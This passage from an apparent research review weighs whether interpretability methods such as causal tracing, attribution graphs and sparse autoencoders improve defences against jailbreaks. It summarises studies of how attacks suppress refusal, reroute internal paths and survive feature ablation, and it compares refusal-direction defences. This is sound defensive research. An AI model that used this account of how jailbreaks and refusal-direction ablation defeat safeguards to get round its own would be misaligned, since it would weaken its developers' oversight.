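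ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact a model has learned, such as which country a city is in, by altering one matrix in one feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. They presumed that the fact was stored in the layers where restoring the activations brought the answer back.

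Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit to a particular fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and edited each one at nine different layers. They then compared two scores:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

edit score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

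The first uses the probability of the true answer, and the second uses the probability of the new, false answer. Suppose the true answer has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the researcher restores some layers. The tracing effect is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.5, so restoring those layers recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

Edit scores did not generally rise with the tracing effect, as they would if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

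Those two percentages overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

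"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing finds the layers that carry the information in the unedited model, but editing other layers may have more effect. Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and the editing method ROME works better on average when it edits there. The evidence covers only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the findings might not apply to refusal.

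### Three ways to blame a layer

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared diagnosis with repair more directly. They gave models school mathematics problems from GSM8K containing typing errors, scanning errors, misplaced spaces, switched capitals, speech-like errors or words replaced by others that sound the same. For each layer they measured:

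1. Sensitivity, which is how far the noise moves the activations. They averaged the activations over all tokens and computed 1 − cos(clean average, noisy average).
2. Causality, which is the share of failed problems that the model solves after the researchers replace that layer's noisy activations with clean ones.
3. Repair, which is the change in accuracy on noisy problems after they train a rank-4 adapter on a group of about five layers around it.

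Patching is hard to trust if it fails even when researchers replace the activations at every layer, so Labiosa and colleagues relied on it only where this full replacement recovered at least 80 per cent of the failed problems. Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B passed, with 100 and 90 per cent. The table gives rank correlations between measures across layers, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5 per cent level.

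| Model | Passed the patching check | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yes | −0.88* | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | −0.72* | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | No | −0.75* | +0.69* | −0.73* |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

Sensitivity and causality are mismatched in both models that passed. A defender who strengthens the layers where activations change most may therefore be strengthening those where restoration helps least. The Phi-3.5 figure is puzzling, though, because the paper describes that model's divergence as largest in the early layers, where patching also works best. The divergence may peak at the first layer and fall before the layers where patching is most effective.

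The last column matters most for defences that start from patching, but its results are inconclusive. The correlations for the two reliable models have opposite signs, and neither is significant. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each model provides only about three to five independent observations. Patching may be a poor guide to repair, but these correlations can't establish that.

### Where the adapters did least harm

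A second experiment compared adapters in different parts of each model. The table shows the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points. It leaves out Mistral, where a badly chosen learning rate hurt the adapters, and Gemma, where no adapter had much effect.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
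| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest group | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers flagged by the diagnostics were the worst places for an adapter. For patching, the table supports only a weaker conclusion. On the two models where patching was reliable, the flagged layers were worse places for an adapter than the deepest layers, but they weren't always the worst. On Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters caused a loss of about one point, while the largest loss came at layers 10 to 14. On Llama, patching worked best at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8. Adapters at layers 5 to 9 caused the largest loss in the table, but when the researchers later retrained the adapters and included layers 10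 to 14, the loss at those layers was 12.2 points. Patching was unreliable on Qwen, so the researchers had used weight and gradient statistics to flag the group of layers that proved worst.

The proposed explanation is that an early adapter changes the input to every later layer, even when the text is clean. Measurements on clean problems confirmed that early adapters changed later activations the most. But accuracy fell the most with adapters in the middle layers, so the explanation is incomplete.

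Patching also has an advantage over any adapter because it inserts the right activation for each problem, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every input. A gate that keeps the adapter off for ordinary prompts would avoid some of the damage, but Labiosa and colleagues did not test one in this comparison. Their best adapter gained only 1.1 points, so the experiment mostly compares how much the adapters harm performance. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose an answer, most of the differences disappeared.

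The study's results on scale cover only sensitivity. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5, this ratio rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. In Llama, it rose from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion. Noise therefore builds up later in larger models of these families. The study did not compare all three rankings across sizes, so it is unknown whether they also agree less as models grow.

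Typing errors are also random, whereas an attacker searches for text that suppresses refusal. Experiments on suppressed heads by Yin and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak may depend on a few components in a way that random noise does not.

### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks and intervened on the structures they identified, but the intervention failed in all four cases they tried. The abstract of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, nevertheless claims that such interventions improved robustness, which would support repairing a model where its weakness is located.

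An attribution graph maps which internal features influence which others on a given prompt. To obtain the features, Wagle and colleagues trained transcoders, small networks that reproduce a feed-forward layer's output using only a few active features at a time. The connection from feature i to feature j has the weight

wᵢⱼ = (∂uⱼ/∂aᵢ) · aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and uⱼ is the input to feature j. Multiplying the weights along a path gives its strength A, and the effect of an attack on the path is

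rerouting = |A_attack − A_clean| / A_clean

For example, a path with weights 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If an attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and the rerouting is 0.75.

The researchers tested 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B, of which 4 succeeded. Average rerouting over the 20 strongest paths correlated with success (r = 0.46, p = 0.010), while three simpler measures, including the number of suppressed features, did not. They then switched off the three features that each successful attack had activated most strongly, but the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases.

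Wagle and colleagues infer that jailbreaks act through many features at once. This is plausible, since the three features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the activation that the attacks added. But they chose features by how active they were, and a very active feature may have little effect on the answer. They also tested the intervention only four times. It failed each time, but by the same calculation used for attack success rates, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 60 per cent.

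A more basic problem is that each attack was compared with a harmless request, such as a question about cooking, instead of the same harmful request without the attack. The differences between the graphs therefore mix the effect of the jailbreak with the effect of asking for something harmful.

The correlation is fragile too. It came from layers 0 to 5, and fell to 0.21 and lost significance when the researchers extended the analysis to layer 15. They attribute this to poor transcoders in the added layers, but according to their table, the transcoder for layer 3, which was in the original analysis, explained only 21 per cent of the variation in that layer's output. On 500 further pairs about unrelated topics, the rerouting score was always zero because the paired graphs shared no paths.

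### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Defenders might locate weaknesses more accurately if they had better units to search through than heads and layers. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to provide them. An SAE converts an activation x into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d:

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

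A common form of training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero fᵢ)

The second term favours explanations that use few features. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written with the first two directions, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or with the third alone, at strength 2. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, so the penalty selects the one that uses only the third direction. If that direction represented harmful intent, a defender could read it or adjust it without disturbing much else.

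In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this hope by trying to detect harmful intent. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar attacks than a linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation and might learn spurious patterns. They trained both on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B from 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also added instructions that made harmful text innocuous, so that a classifier could not succeed by reacting to alarming words.

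The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using five or more SAE features nearly matched it on familiar prompts but generalized less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, though not enough to close the gap. The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

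The SAEs had nevertheless helped the probe, because inspecting their features showed Smith and colleagues that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before training the classifiers, since the probe might otherwise have learned to recognise question marks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such dataset flaws about as well. Across the tasks they studied, adding SAEs to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent gain.

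In a reply to the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the test could not settle whether SAEs divide activations into the right concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. A co-author of the post answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks like detecting harmful intent, so losing to a probe still counts against them. Marks also pointed out that a linear probe is an ordinary classifier if nobody uses the direction it finds for anything else. On that view, a successful probe-based defence is not evidence that mechanistic understanding helps.

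More recent evidence suggests that SAEs may often find the wrong features. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that, on artificial data with known true features, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a defender has found the features the model uses.

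*On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a 2025 MIT thesis by Hernandez, describes a method that doesn't require finding the harmful features. It follows a rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions it needs. The developer specifies the knowledge and abilities a model should keep, and filters built from SAEs restrict everything else. Hernandez reports that the filters were safer than either careful prompting or fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, but left room for improvement. The approach would suit a model with a narrow job better than a general assistant, which needs most of its knowledge and abilities.

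### Comparisons that would credit the finding

To show that a mechanistic finding improved a defence, researchers would have to change only whether the defence uses it. They could compare the defence with one that applies the same repair to random components, one that lets training choose the components, and ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and compute. None of the redesigns is known to have outperformed all three alternatives.

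Random components are the easiest control to beat. In ASGuard, removing the chosen heads weakened the attack more than removing random ones, but the full procedure also worked to some extent on random heads. For methods that ablate a direction, a random direction would be too weak a control, as it was in the test of ReFAT's worst-case claim. A fairer control would be a direction unrelated to refusal along which activations vary as much as they do along the ablated one.

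Mechanistic methods have done less well on the harder test of comparison with components chosen by training. AttentionSwitch, which learns its heads during training, stopped more attacks than the same scaling method applied to heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure. Defences based on the refusal direction can be compared in a similar way with latent adversarial training, which finds its disturbance by gradient search. Fail-closed training had a lower attack success rate than latent adversarial training, but the difference was not significant. ReFAT had mixed results against latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B but needed far less computation. Knowing the refusal direction may therefore be more useful for reducing computation than for adding protection.

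ReFAT shows the clearest improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, since it was much harder to attack than a model trained on the same examples without ablation. Random ablation also helped DeepRefusal. ASIDE generally did better than delimiters after training on the same data, although its rotation came from an argument about how models receive text, not from tracing a failure to a component. AttentionSwitch matched full fine-tuning on attack success with far less over-refusal, but training chose its heads, so the improvement comes from the scaling method. Zou and colleagues picked the layers for circuit breakers without tracing anything, so that method's success doesn't show whether locating a weakness helps repair it.

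Even with equal data, fail-closed training takes much longer than DeepRefusal, and the extra compute could explain some of the difference between them. Coalson and Hong compared cumulative removal with removing only the newest direction in each round, keeping the number of rounds equal. This comparison shows that cumulative removal helps protect against ablation. They would have to run the six prompt attacks on both models to show that it also helps protect against jailbreak prompts.

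Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the scoring favours one side. Labiosa and colleagues once believed that an adapter in the middle of Phi-3.5 had raised accuracy on noisy problems by 7.3 points. Their software cut answers off after 100 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong, which favoured any change that shortened answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.
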